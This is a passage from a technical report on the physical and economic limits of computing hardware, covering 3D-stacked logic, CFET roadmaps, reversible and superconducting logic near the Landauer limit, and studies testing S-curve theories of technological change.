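| Layers | Power | Temperature above coolant | Energy per operation needed to stay at 50 °C above coolant |
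|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 W | 50 °C | 1 picojoule |
| 2 | 200 W | 100 °C | 0.5 |
| 4 | 400 W | 200 °C | 0.25 |
| 8 | 800 W | 400 °C | 0.125 |

Even with the energy saved by shorter wires, two layers would be too hot for most chips. With the 15 per cent saving calculated above, the two-layer chip gives off 171 watts instead of 200, which is still 71 per cent more per square millimetre than the single layer. Designers could run both layers at half speed, but the chip would then do no more work than a single layer at full speed. They might at least lower the voltage, and a 10 per cent cut would save 19 per cent of the energy.

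Under Dennard scaling, each shrink reduced the energy a transistor used, but stacking brings no such automatic saving. In *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) suggest cooling stacks with liquid in tiny channels and with "thermal scaffolding", heat-conducting structures inside the stack. Better cooling would allow more layers, but each further doubling of the layers would need cooling twice as effective again.

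### The temperature limit in manufacturing

Factories need very high temperatures to make good silicon transistors, so building a second layer on top of the first exposes the first to that heat. In IBM's tests of conventional methods, the lower transistors' threshold voltage rose from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and their gates leaked about a hundred times as much current. IBM has since made lower transistors that survive more than 900 °C, according to the VLSI Symposium.

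Metal wiring tolerates less heat, and SemiAnalysis puts the limit for work among a chip's wiring layers at about 400 °C, which is too low for the usual way of making silicon transistors. Monolithic 3D therefore needs materials that can be deposited at lower temperatures, such as carbon nanotubes or crystals a few atoms thick.

### Stacked transistor pairs on the roadmap

Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the large chipmakers, expects CFETs to enter production in about 2033. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports, for each node, the distance from one gate to the next and the height of the standard cells from which designers assemble a chip. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of the area a circuit needs.

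| Node | Expected | Gate pitch × cell height | Area | Density gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Now | 48 × 132 nm | 6,336 nm² | |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 nm | 5,175 nm² | 22% |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 nm | 4,116 nm² | 26% |
| A7 (first CFET) | 2033 | 42 × 80 nm | 3,360 nm² | 23% |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 nm | 2,688 nm² | 25% |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 nm | 1,950 nm² | 38% |

Density would rise 3.2-fold in about 13 years, or 9 to 10 per cent a year. The switch to CFETs brings no larger gain than the step before it. In a 2023 talk that SemiWiki covered, TSMC estimated that a CFET reduces area by a factor of only 1.5 to 2, since the vertical wiring takes up room. Imec's roadmap spreads that gain over several nodes.

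Speed hardly improves. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* reports simulations of a ring of 15 inverters, whose frequency shows how fast the transistors switch. Smaller cells leave room only for narrower channels, which carry less current. To match N2's speed, designers would have to reduce the capacitance around the gates at A7, add an insulating wall between neighbouring transistors at A5, and use a different crystal orientation for each type of transistor at A3. These changes resemble strained silicon and high-k gates, which made it worthwhile to keep shrinking transistors but did not make research more productive.

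The introduction of CFETs has slipped by about five years from 2028, the date reported in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*. Forecasts for stacking in general have also been early. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) cites an industry roadmap that expected further shrinking to become uneconomic by 2021, with vertical layers increasing density after that. The new date for CFETs is more plausible. TSMC showed its first CFET with a gate pitch of 48 nanometres in 2023, and Shalf (2020), in *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law*, estimates that a new transistor takes about ten years to get from the laboratory into production, which would put CFETs in production in about 2033.

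Prototypes have already reached the dimensions imec expects for 2033. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, Samsung presented stacked transistors with a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, and Intel presented inverters at 45 nanometres that ran on 0.3 to 1 volt. TSMC was due to present a 101-stage ring oscillator at a conference in December 2025, according to EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025).

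A processor needs billions of working transistors, but the companies have said little about yield. TrendForce's *IMEC Rolled out Functional Monolithic CFET Device* (2024) reports that imec could raise the survival rate of the upper transistors from 11 to 79 per cent by moving the lower transistor's contacts to the back of the wafer.

### IBM's nanostack

IBM announced its own version, the nanostack, in June 2026. When one transistor sits directly above another, the wires to each must go around the other, which takes up space. IBM offsets the two so that each has a direct connection. It finishes the p-type transistors first, bonds a thin layer of silicon over them and builds the n-type transistors in that layer. Electrons and holes move best along different directions in a silicon crystal, and the added layer lets IBM use the best crystal direction for each type of transistor.

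More Than Moore calculates that the offset design reduces the area of a basic cell by 51 per cent compared with IBM's 2-nanometre process, while direct stacking would reduce it by 35 per cent. But no manufacturer's production process has yet matched the best-case density of the 2-nanometre chip that IBM announced in 2021.

IBM has demonstrated a working inverter, but its figures for speed and energy are projections, and two IBM sources give different energy figures. IBM (2026) projects up to 70 per cent greater energy efficiency, which means up to 41 per cent less energy for the same work, while IBM Research's *What is a nanostack* projects 70 per cent less energy. With twice as many transistors per unit of area at the same speed, heat per area would rise by 18 per cent under the first figure and fall by 40 per cent under the second. If designers chose IBM's alternative of 50 per cent more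 speed at the same power, heat per area would double.

IBM thinks it could reach production in as little as five years. It first needs a bonding layer that conducts heat better, ways to inspect buried transistors, and design software that can handle stacked circuits.

### Carbon nanotubes and two-dimensional materials

The most complete monolithic 3D chip so far came from SkyWater, an American contract manufacturer, and four universities. Carnegie Mellon University's *Scalable Connectivity for Ising Machines* (2025) describes it as silicon CMOS with layers of resistive memory and carbon-nanotube transistors added on top at 415 °C or less. The nanotube transistors select memory cells about as well as silicon ones do. Using them for this frees the silicon underneath for the circuits that read the memory, so the chip can read more data at once. It has four times the bandwidth and throughput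 of a flat chip with the same footprint.

Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) confirms the factor of four from early hardware tests. The team also simulated versions with more layers and found up to a twelvefold gain on AI programs. It sees a route to a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement in the energy-delay product (energy use multiplied by running time), but has not built anything close to that.

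The flat chip in the comparison uses the same technology, with features of 90 to 130 nanometres. Intel's 90-nanometre chips date from 2003, so the result does not show that the new chip can compete with a modern processor. To compete, a leading manufacturer would have to repeat the result with much smaller transistors. Progress has also been slow. SkyWater began the work in 2018 under a $61 million programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

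Kurzweil wanted nanotubes to replace silicon, but in SkyWater's chip they help silicon circuits access their memory. Researchers at Peking University have built CFETs entirely from nanotubes. According to TrendForce, these form logic gates, a memory cell and a five-stage ring oscillator, whereas TSMC's silicon one has 101 stages.

Transistors with channels made of two-dimensional materials are less advanced. The channels are so thin that the gate can control all of the current even in a very short transistor. Imec has made such transistors with contacts 50 nanometres apart, using modern factory equipment. It used molybdenum disulphide for the n-type transistors and tungsten diselenide for the p-type ones, and had to transfer the materials onto the wafer in small pieces.

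### Whether layers can multiply as transistors did

Flash memory is the one product in which manufacturers have added layers year after year. By the early 2010s, flat flash cells had become so small that they held few electrons and interfered with neighbouring cells. Samsung began selling flash with 24 layers in 2013, and could use larger cells again because it no longer depended on shrinking them. The industry reached 96 layers in 2018, and SK Hynix began producing 321 in late 2024. The number of layers doubled about every two and a half years until 2018 and about every three and a half years since.

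Stacking flash memory in many layers was affordable because the layers share most manufacturing steps. The factory deposits a tall stack of alternating films, etches narrow holes through many of them together and fills the holes to form a memory cell at every level. An extra layer mainly requires two more films. Each layer of logic, by contrast, needs its own patterning steps. The table illustrates the difference with invented costs. A one-layer chip of either type costs 100, but each extra layer adds 1 for flash and 60 for logic.

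| Layers | Flash: cost per layer | Logic: cost per layer | Logic, if each layer ruins 5% of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| 2 | 50.5 | 80 | 89 |
| 4 | 26 | 70 | 86 |
| 8 | 13 | 65 | 98 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 61 | about 1,600 |

Stacking layers makes logic only slightly cheaper, and when defects are taken into account, its cost is lowest at three or four layers. Moore described the same trade-off for components, where adding more to a chip spreads the fixed costs but loses more chips to defects. Chip stacking avoids part of the problem because manufacturers can test each chip before bonding it. IBM told More Than Moore that it has not yet tried testing the lower transistors of a nanostack before adding the upper ones.

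Even for flash, the cost per layer approaches a minimum. In the example, going from 128 to 256 layers saves 22 per cent per layer, whereas the first doubling saved half. Adding layers also makes physical problems worse. The cells in a hole form a chain, and a longer chain passes less current. Taller stacks also warp the wafer and enlarge the block of cells that the chip has to erase together.

To get around these limits, Kioxia and Sandisk bonded two arrays of 218 layers each and stored four bits per cell. They see this as a step towards more than 1,000 layers. But each array needs its own deposition and etching, so bonding a second array roughly doubles the cost of making the cells. The saving comes mostly from sharing one set of control circuits.

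Flash also avoids the heat problem, because a chip reads or writes only a small share of its cells at any moment. Logic transistors are useful only when they switch, which generates heat. IBM argues that it can add more layers to a nanostack because each layer has its own signal and power lines, but each layer would also add heat and cost. Doubling the number of logic layers is therefore closer to a one-time jump in level than to another round of Dennard scaling.

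Main memory is a better candidate for repeated stacking because it also leaves most of its cells idle. Samsung has built a prototype of DRAM, the usual kind of main memory, with 16 layers of cells. Each cell needs a capacitor as well as a transistor, and Samsung lays the capacitors on their sides to fit them into the stack.

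## Reversible, adiabatic and superconducting logic and the Landauer limit

Stacked logic overheats because nearly all the energy used to switch a transistor turns into heat. Erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, and present chips release thousands of times more. Reversible computers would avoid erasing bits and recover most of the energy they use, so in principle they could go below the minimum. The best-documented recent test chip saved about 30 per cent, and larger savings require slower circuits and therefore more silicon.

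### The minimum heat for erasing a bit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Landauer modeled a bit as a particle in one of two wells separated by a barrier, with the left well representing 0 and the right well 1. Resetting the bit to 1 must leave the particle on the right, wherever it started. Without friction, no single push can do this, because the laws of motion also work in reverse, and the reversed particle would have to reach two different wells from the same starting place. A reset therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

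The least possible heat follows from entropy, which is k ln W for a system with W equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant. An unknown bit has two possible states and a reset bit has one, so the reset lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives the Landauer limit:

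Q ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A switch that worked with so little energy would be useless because random thermal motion would flip it too often. The chance of the particle crossing a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt, which is one half when E = kT ln 2. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has 80 billion transistors and a clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz. If each transistor has one chance to fail per cycle, there are about 4.6 × 10²⁷ chances a year. Limiting errors to one a year requires an E of about 64 kT, roughly 90 times the Landauer limit. In MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), DeBenedictis, then at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gave a range of 40 to 100 kT, depending on how reliable the gate has to be.

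### The energy of gates and wires

Today's gates use far more than 64 kT. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* gives the energy of a gate at the 3-nanometre node as about 5 attojoules (5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules), about 1,700 times the Landauer limit.

The wire attached to a gate uses more energy than the gate does. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) infer that the H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire to charge for each transistor that switches. At their figure of 2 picofarads per centimetre and a supply of 0.7 volts, charging and discharging that wire uses about 24 attojoules. Gate and wire together use about 10,000 times the Landauer limit, and the wire accounts for four-fifths of that energy. DeBenedictis estimated in 2014 that wires used 75 to 90 per cent of the energy.

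Ho and colleagues list 600 femtojoules for sending one bit along a wire across a chip, which is about 20,000 times as much as the gate and its local wire use. Published figures for a gate's energy use differ by a factor of a hundred or more, largely because they include different lengths of wire and come from different generations of transistor.

### How far computing could still improve

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) convert the Landauer limit into operations per joule in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough note from the research organisation Forethought. At the limit, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimate that today's chips perform about 10¹³, which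 leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude for improvement.

Davidson and colleagues describe this as the limit for irreversible computing, but an ordinary multiplier could not reach it. Ho and colleagues cite a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which add three bits) and 4 half adders (which add two). The same layout for 8 bits needs 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. A full adder usually contains five gates and a half adder two, so the 8-bit circuit has 64 + 240 + 16 = 320 gates. Each gate holds one bit of an intermediate result until the next multiplication overwrites it, so the circuit can erase about 320 bits per multiplication instead of 10.

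| Assumption | Operations per joule | Orders of magnitude above today | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures per operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 | 22 |
| 320 erasures | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 | 17 |
| 320 erasures at 64 kT each | 10¹⁶ | 3.0 | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate for CMOS, including wires | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 | 7 |

The last row converts Ho and colleagues' estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations on 4-bit numbers, assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Their uncertainty is large, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. The middle rows may be too pessimistic by up to a factor of ten, because a gate whose output stays the same uses almost no energy, and Ho and colleagues think as few as a tenth of the transistors might switch. The rows also leave out control circuits, and including them would make the figures worse.

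Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, 22 doublings would take almost 60 years and 7 would take 19 years. Most of the difference between the two depends on whether engineers can build circuits that do not erase their intermediate results and do not turn all their switching energy into heat.

### Computing without erasing

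An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Landauer called such operations logically irreversible. He also described a three-bit gate that avoids this loss. It passes on two of its inputs, p and q, and flips the third, r, only when p and q are both 1. If r starts at 0, it ends up as p AND q. Engineers now call this the Toffoli gate. Edward Fredkin proposed another gate, which swaps q and r when p is 1.

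| Input (p, q, r) | Toffoli gate | Fredkin gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |

No output appears twice in either column, so the output always reveals the input.

Landauer doubted that a computer made of reversible gates would be useful. Every AND needs a fresh 0 and leaves behind unneeded bits, so a long program fills the memory with them. Clearing the memory for the next program erases about as many bits as the gates had avoided erasing.

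Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way round this in 1973. Bennett, in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, pointed out that the leftover bits are not random, because the computation that produced them can also remove them:

1. The computer runs the program forwards and records whatever each step would otherwise lose.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing.
3. It runs the program backwards. This turns the records back into blanks and restores the original input.

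A multiplier could handle its 320 intermediate bits this way and lose only the inputs and results that the computer no longer needs.

The method takes about twice as many steps as the original program and stores a record of each original step, so a program with a million steps needs memory for a million records. Bennett suggested splitting a long program into segments and clearing the records after each segment. If the program works with 100 cells of memory, 100 segments of 10,000 steps need only 10,000 records at a time, plus 100 saved states of 100 cells each, or 20,000 cells in all. Removing the saved states requires running the whole procedure backwards, which brings the total to about four steps for each original one.

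Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also recovers the electrical energy of its signals. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* stresses that a logically reversible program on ordinary hardware still gives off heat.

### Charging a wire slowly

An ordinary gate charges a wire by connecting it directly to the supply. Charging the wire's capacitance C to voltage V draws energy CV² from the supply. Half of this becomes heat in the transistor during charging, and the other half becomes heat when the gate later connects the wire to ground. Using a larger resistance slows the switching but doesn't change the total heat.

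Adiabatic logic instead raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the wire's voltage keeps up with it. If the rise takes time T, the current is CV/T. The heat in a resistance R is the current squared, times R, times T:

heat = (CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

Raising the supply voltage gradually over ten times RC, the circuit's natural charging time, loses a tenth of CV², compared with half of CV² for an ordinary gate. Taking twice as long halves the loss. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply.

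Halving the speed therefore halves the energy per operation and cuts a chip's power to a quarter. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, explained to FirstPrinciples that two such chips do as much work as one fast chip while using half the power. Slowing the chip further eventually stops saving energy, because the transistors leak throughout the longer ramp. The table uses invented figures and assumes that each operation at full speed loses 100 units of energy to switching and 1 unit to leakage.

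| Slowdown, and chips needed for the same work | Energy per operation without leakage | With leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | 50 | 52 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 101 |

In this example the best slowdown is tenfold, and it reduces energy use only by a factor of five. A fair comparison would slow the ordinary chip too, since a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, therefore considers an adiabatic circuit's energy figure meaningless unless its speed is also reported.

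Thornton describes other drawbacks. Most adiabatic designs carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. They also charge every part of the circuit in every cycle, whereas an ordinary circuit uses energy mainly where a signal changes. An ordinary gate loses half of CV² at each change, so if a tenth of the signals change in each cycle, an ordinary circuit loses an average of 0.05 × CV² per wire per cycle. An adiabatic circuit loses (RC/T) × CV² on the ramp up and the same again on the ramp down, so it saves energy only if each ramp lasts longer than 40 times RC.

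Thornton also argues that reversible logic is useful as soon as designers try to recover energy, long before chips approach the Landauer limit. This answers the common objection that the limit is too far below the energy of real gates to matter. To recover the charge on a wire, a circuit needs a signal that indicates whether the wire is charged. If the circuit has already discarded the data needed to produce that signal, the charge goes to ground. An erasure in an adiabatic chip therefore dissipates the full CV² instead of kT ln 2.

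### Test chips

Adiabatic circuits have worked on a small scale for decades. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites one design in 130-nanometre CMOS that cut measured energy use about fivefold, and another that cut it tenfold in simulation. Some commercial chips have used part of the idea. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) reports that AMD's processors from 2012 recycled the energy of their clock signal and so used 24 per cent less energy, though this figure probably applies to the clock network and not to the whole chip.

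The power supply has been the harder part. If the circuit that produces the ramps wastes energy, it can cancel the saving in the logic. Vaire's supply is a resonator, in which energy swings back and forth, built on the same chip as the logic. Michael Frank, who worked on reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s and later joined Vaire, told Science News that the company's Ice River was the first chip to combine the two (*This experimental computer chip reuses energy*).

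Vaire deliberately kept the logic simple. It consists of shift registers and adders in a 22-nanometre process, and simulations predicted a 50 per cent energy saving (Clarke, *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*). In May 2025 the company told Kahn (2025) that early tests suggested a similar saving, but nobody outside the company had verified this. When Vaire tested Ice River in August 2025, the chip used around 30 per cent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation.

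Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that, at 500 megahertz, the chip achieved an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If the factor is the ratio of ordinary to actual energy use, the savings are 44 and 29 per cent, so the widely reported 30 per cent is for the adder. Two successive gains of that size would double energy efficiency. For comparison, Intel claims a 38 per cent saving at the same speed for the single step from Intel 3 to 18A.

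Vaire forecasts a 4,000-fold gain within 10 to 15 years and plans a mechanical resonator that would recover 99.97 per cent of the energy, according to Boing Boing (2025), which draws on an IEEE Spectrum article. The resonator's 0.03 per cent loss would limit the gain to about 3,300-fold even if the logic lost nothing. To approach that limit, the ramps in the logic would also have to last thousands of times RC, with correspondingly little leakage.

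Vaire planned a second chip to focus on the logic and compete with ordinary chips on speed, power and area at once. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* still described the resonator as a promising component that needed further demonstrations.

### Superconducting logic after IBM

The superconducting computer that IBM cancelled in 1983 used gates that could not reset themselves. In the mid-1980s, researchers in Moscow solved this problem with rapid single flux quantum (RSFQ) logic. If the junction is pictured as a particle on a washboard, they added enough friction for the particle to roll over one ridge and stop in the next groove. Each step produces a voltage pulse lasting a few picoseconds, and the junction is ready again almost immediately. A pulse means 1 and its absence means 0.

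A pulse uses energy roughly equal to the critical current times the flux quantum. For a critical current of 100 microamps, that is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 0.2 attojoules. If removing one joule at 4.2 kelvin takes 500 joules at room temperature, a pulse uses about 100 attojoules once cooling is included, more than the 29 estimated above for a silicon gate and its local wire. Early RSFQ circuits also lost energy continuously in the resistors that supplied their current, though later versions mostly eliminated this. Superconducting wires still have a large advantage over long distances, because a pulse can cross a chip with hardly any loss.

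Cooling does not get around the Landauer limit either. At 4.2 kelvin the limit is 4 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit, 71 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 70 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, which brings the total back to exactly the room-temperature limit.

*Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, October 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that, at −269 °C, uses an estimated five times the Landauer limit in energy to switch. Its developers claim a million-fold energy advantage over today's chips, before counting the energy used for cooling. With a refrigerator that uses 500 joules to remove each joule of heat, the advantage would be about 2,000-fold, which is still large but applies to one bit rather than a working memory.

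The adiabatic quantum flux parametron (AQFP) is the superconducting design closest to adiabatic CMOS, and it closely resembles Landauer's particle. A slowly changing current turns one hollow into two, and a weak input signal tips the particle into one of them before the hump between them has grown. Because the change is gradual, little energy turns into heat.

*Zeptojoule Computing*, a set of slides for an MIT thesis, models AI hardware built from these circuits. An array of multipliers uses a fifth as much energy as the same design in CMOS, and a complete system uses at least 15.7 times less when the language model GPT-3 processes a prompt. The multiplications alone could use a hundred times less energy, but slow on-chip memory reduces the saving, and fetching data from main memory then dominates the energy use. IBM's Josephson computer also lacked memory to match its fast gates. The slides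 report a register file 450 times as dense as an earlier one, which held 1.66 bits per square millimetre. The denser file still holds only about 750 bits per square millimetre, whereas silicon memory holds tens of millions.

### Whether the saving is worth the extra silicon

Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University in Boston, found Ice River exciting but told Science News that adiabatic computing is slow, and that adding chips to make up for it raises the cost. A simple model shows how serious this is. Let M be the cost of the chips needed at full speed and P the cost of their electricity. Running n times slower takes n times as many chips and, ignoring leakage, a fraction 1/n of the electricity:

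total cost = n × M + P/n

The total cost is lowest when n is the square root of P/M. Slowing down therefore saves money only if electricity costs more than the chips, and a tenfold slowdown is best only if electricity costs a hundred times as much. Ho and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity for five years at about $3,000. Running at half speed would require another $30,000 of chips to save $1,500 of electricity. Much of the $30,000 is Nvidia's profit, but slowing down would not save money even if the chips cost only as much as their electricity.

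DeBenedictis said in 2014 that reversible computing could extend progress tremendously if the cost of making each device kept falling, but that cost now falls much more slowly. In price-performance, adiabatic logic is therefore more a way to benefit from cheaper transistors than a replacement for them. It would gain most from stacking layers of logic, although extra layers are still expensive. Ten layers at a tenth of the speed do the work of one fast layer and give off a tenth of its heat, because each operation dissipates a tenth of the energy.

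Electricity prices also understate the value of saving power where a data centre cannot get a bigger supply or a device depends on a battery. DeBenedictis suggested spacecraft and medical implants as applications. Thornton thinks general-purpose processors are an unlikely application and proposes circuits that constantly repeat one calculation, including those that do the arithmetic in AI accelerators.

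The case for more research is that few people have tried. Frank argued in a presentation for Sandia National Laboratories that the remaining problems are difficult but "not insurmountable", and that reversible computing will soon be the only way forward for general digital computing. In 2014 DeBenedictis did not know of anyone with funding to work on it. Designers still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand, and Thornton found no earlier tool that converted ordinary circuits automatically with saving energy as the main goal. The optional optimisation steps in his tool improved 15 of 19 test circuits that he had not used to develop it, and the median circuit needed 9 per cent less energy than the version the tool produces by default. Easy gains of this kind are normal in a young technology, so research productivity might be high for a while.

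Vaire says its staff share "the deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years". In 2014, DeBenedictis forecast that reversible computing would not be in wide use by 2030. He later told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

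## Tests of S-curve theory on competing technologies

Developers of analog, photonic and reversible chips expect their technology to improve quickly while silicon slows down. The management consultant Richard Foster proposed a general theory of this pattern in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. Researchers have since tested the theory against the history of lamps, monitors, batteries and the machines that print chips. Some technologies stalled for decades and then recovered, and some rivals overtook each other more than once. The theory is therefore a poor guide to whether or when CMOS will be replaced.

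### Foster's predictions

*Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) summarises Foster's reasoning. At first, researchers are learning and many experiments fail, so performance hardly improves. Once they understand the technology, the same amount of research produces much larger gains. The gains shrink again as the technology approaches a limit set by physics or by its basic design.

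S-curve theory predicts that a new technology starts out performing worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. The old technology should flatten first because it is further along its curve, so a company that noticed the flattening could switch in time.

S-curves with different limits look almost the same until one begins to bend. The table shows two hypothetical technologies on logistic curves, the simplest kind of S-curve. Both start at 1 and at first double every two years, but one has a limit of 1,000 and the other 100,000.

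| Year | Performance, limit 1,000 | Performance, limit 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| 14 | 114 | 128 |
| 20 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 28 | 943 | 14,078 |

After ten years the two differ by 3 per cent, which is less than the scatter in most performance data. An analyst fitting a curve at that point could not tell which limit applied, although one is a hundred times the other. The difference becomes obvious only after the first technology has begun to slow down.

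The limit can sometimes be estimated from physics instead, but often only roughly. For example, the estimates in the previous section range from 7 to 22 more doublings in the energy efficiency of computing.

### Long waits and repeated crossings

The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the theory in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using 14 technologies from four markets. They argued that support for S-curves rested on scattered evidence and partly on circular definitions. For instance, if a technology is defined as new because it began a new S-curve, every new technology will have one.

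The technologies tested did not follow the single S-curve that the theory predicts. Their performance typically stayed flat for a long time, jumped, and stayed flat again. The performance curves of some rival pairs crossed several times, while those of others never crossed.

In lighting, for example, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. Sood and Tellis report that a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again after almost 20 years. Anyone applying Foster's theory during the stagnation would have concluded that gas discharge had reached its limit.

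In computer monitors, liquid-crystal displays overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and retook the lead for good in 2001.

The steps are weaker evidence than the long waits between them. Sood and Tellis measured each technology by the best product on sale, so even steady progress in the laboratory would appear as jumps at each product launch. But the delay between launches can hardly explain a wait of 20 years.

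### Forecasts for 25 technologies

In a later study, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tested which shape of curve predicts best. They collected 804 technology-years of data on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, data storage and car batteries. They set aside the last five years of each record, fitted several models to the rest and compared the forecasts with what had happened.

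The Step And Wait model predicts the size of a technology's next jump in performance and the time until it comes. It combines the technology's own record with those of other technologies, so it can make forecasts even for a technology with little history. Dividing the average jump by the average wait gives a long-run growth rate. Magnetic storage improved by about 42 per cent every 15 months on average, and incandescent lamps by about 12 per cent every 20 years.

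These are the median errors of the models that used only past performance. Sood and colleagues measured them on a logarithmic scale, and the last column shows them converted into percentages.

| Forecast | Assumed path | Median error | Approximate error in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Flat, with jumps | 0.20 | 22% |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | 27% |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 31% |
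| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 32% |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 36% |
| Exponential | Constant growth rate | 0.45 | 57% |

All three S-curves did worse than assuming that nothing would change. When Sood and colleagues gave the models more information, such as the number of competing technologies, Step And Wait's error fell to 0.13. No other model had an error below 0.30.

Five years is a short test period, however. Several of these technologies usually went five years or more without improving, which favours a forecast of no change, but nobody would use that forecast for the next 30 years of computing. The sample also lacks processors and logic switches, though it includes computer memory.

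Technologies with more competitors improved in smaller steps and after longer waits, the opposite of what a general sailing-ship effect would produce. Newer technologies also improved faster than older ones. Sood and colleagues had expected this partly because research spending and the number of researchers had grown. They had no data on either, so the faster improvement does not show that research became more productive or that new paradigms reset diminishing returns.

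### Crossing without a stall

A new technology can overtake an incumbent whose improvement has not slowed. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, treat each technology's performance as growing at its own roughly constant rate, from 3.1 to 65 per cent a year across the fields they cite. They use the S-curve only for adoption, the number of people who use a product over time. Adoption flattens when most potential customers have the product, whether or not the technology can still improve.

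If the incumbent improves by a fraction a each year and the challenger by b, then

years until they cross = ln(initial gap) / ln((1 + b)/(1 + a))

Suppose the challenger starts a hundred times worse than the incumbent and improves by 65 per cent a year. It takes 23 years to catch up if the incumbent improves by 35 per cent a year, the rate Bloom and colleagues used for transistor counts, and 11 years if the incumbent slows to 10 per cent. If both improve at the same rate, the challenger never catches up.

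Benson and Magee tested the idea on the replacement of posted CDs and DVDs by music and video sent over the internet. They found that adoption took off at about the time the performance curves crossed. These are only two cases, and constant growth rates cannot explain rival technologies whose performance curves cross more than once. Exponential curves also gave the worst five-year forecasts in the table above, though they may still describe some technologies well over several decades.

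### Changes of lithography equipment

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied why new technologies replace old ones at different speeds within a single industry. They examined ten changes between 1972 and 2009 in lithography equipment, the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Some new machines dominated the market within a year, some took as long as ten years, and others never dominated it. Chipmakers wanted finer patterns throughout the period, so a lack of demand is unlikely to explain the slow and failed replacements.

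Adner and Kapoor found two causes outside the new machine itself. It may lack complements, the other products that customers need before they can use it, such as suitable masks and light-sensitive resins. Meanwhile, improvements in other products may extend the life of the old machine. Together these produce four combinations:

| | Old technology has little room for extension | Old technology can be extended |
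|---|---|---|
| Complements ready | Fast replacement | Long coexistence |
| Complements missing | A delay, then fast replacement | Slowest replacement |

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which entered mass production after their study period, belongs in the slowest group. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres instead of 193. The finest lines that one exposure can print have a half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next, of

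half-pitch = 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. This is a theoretical minimum, and factories work somewhat above it.

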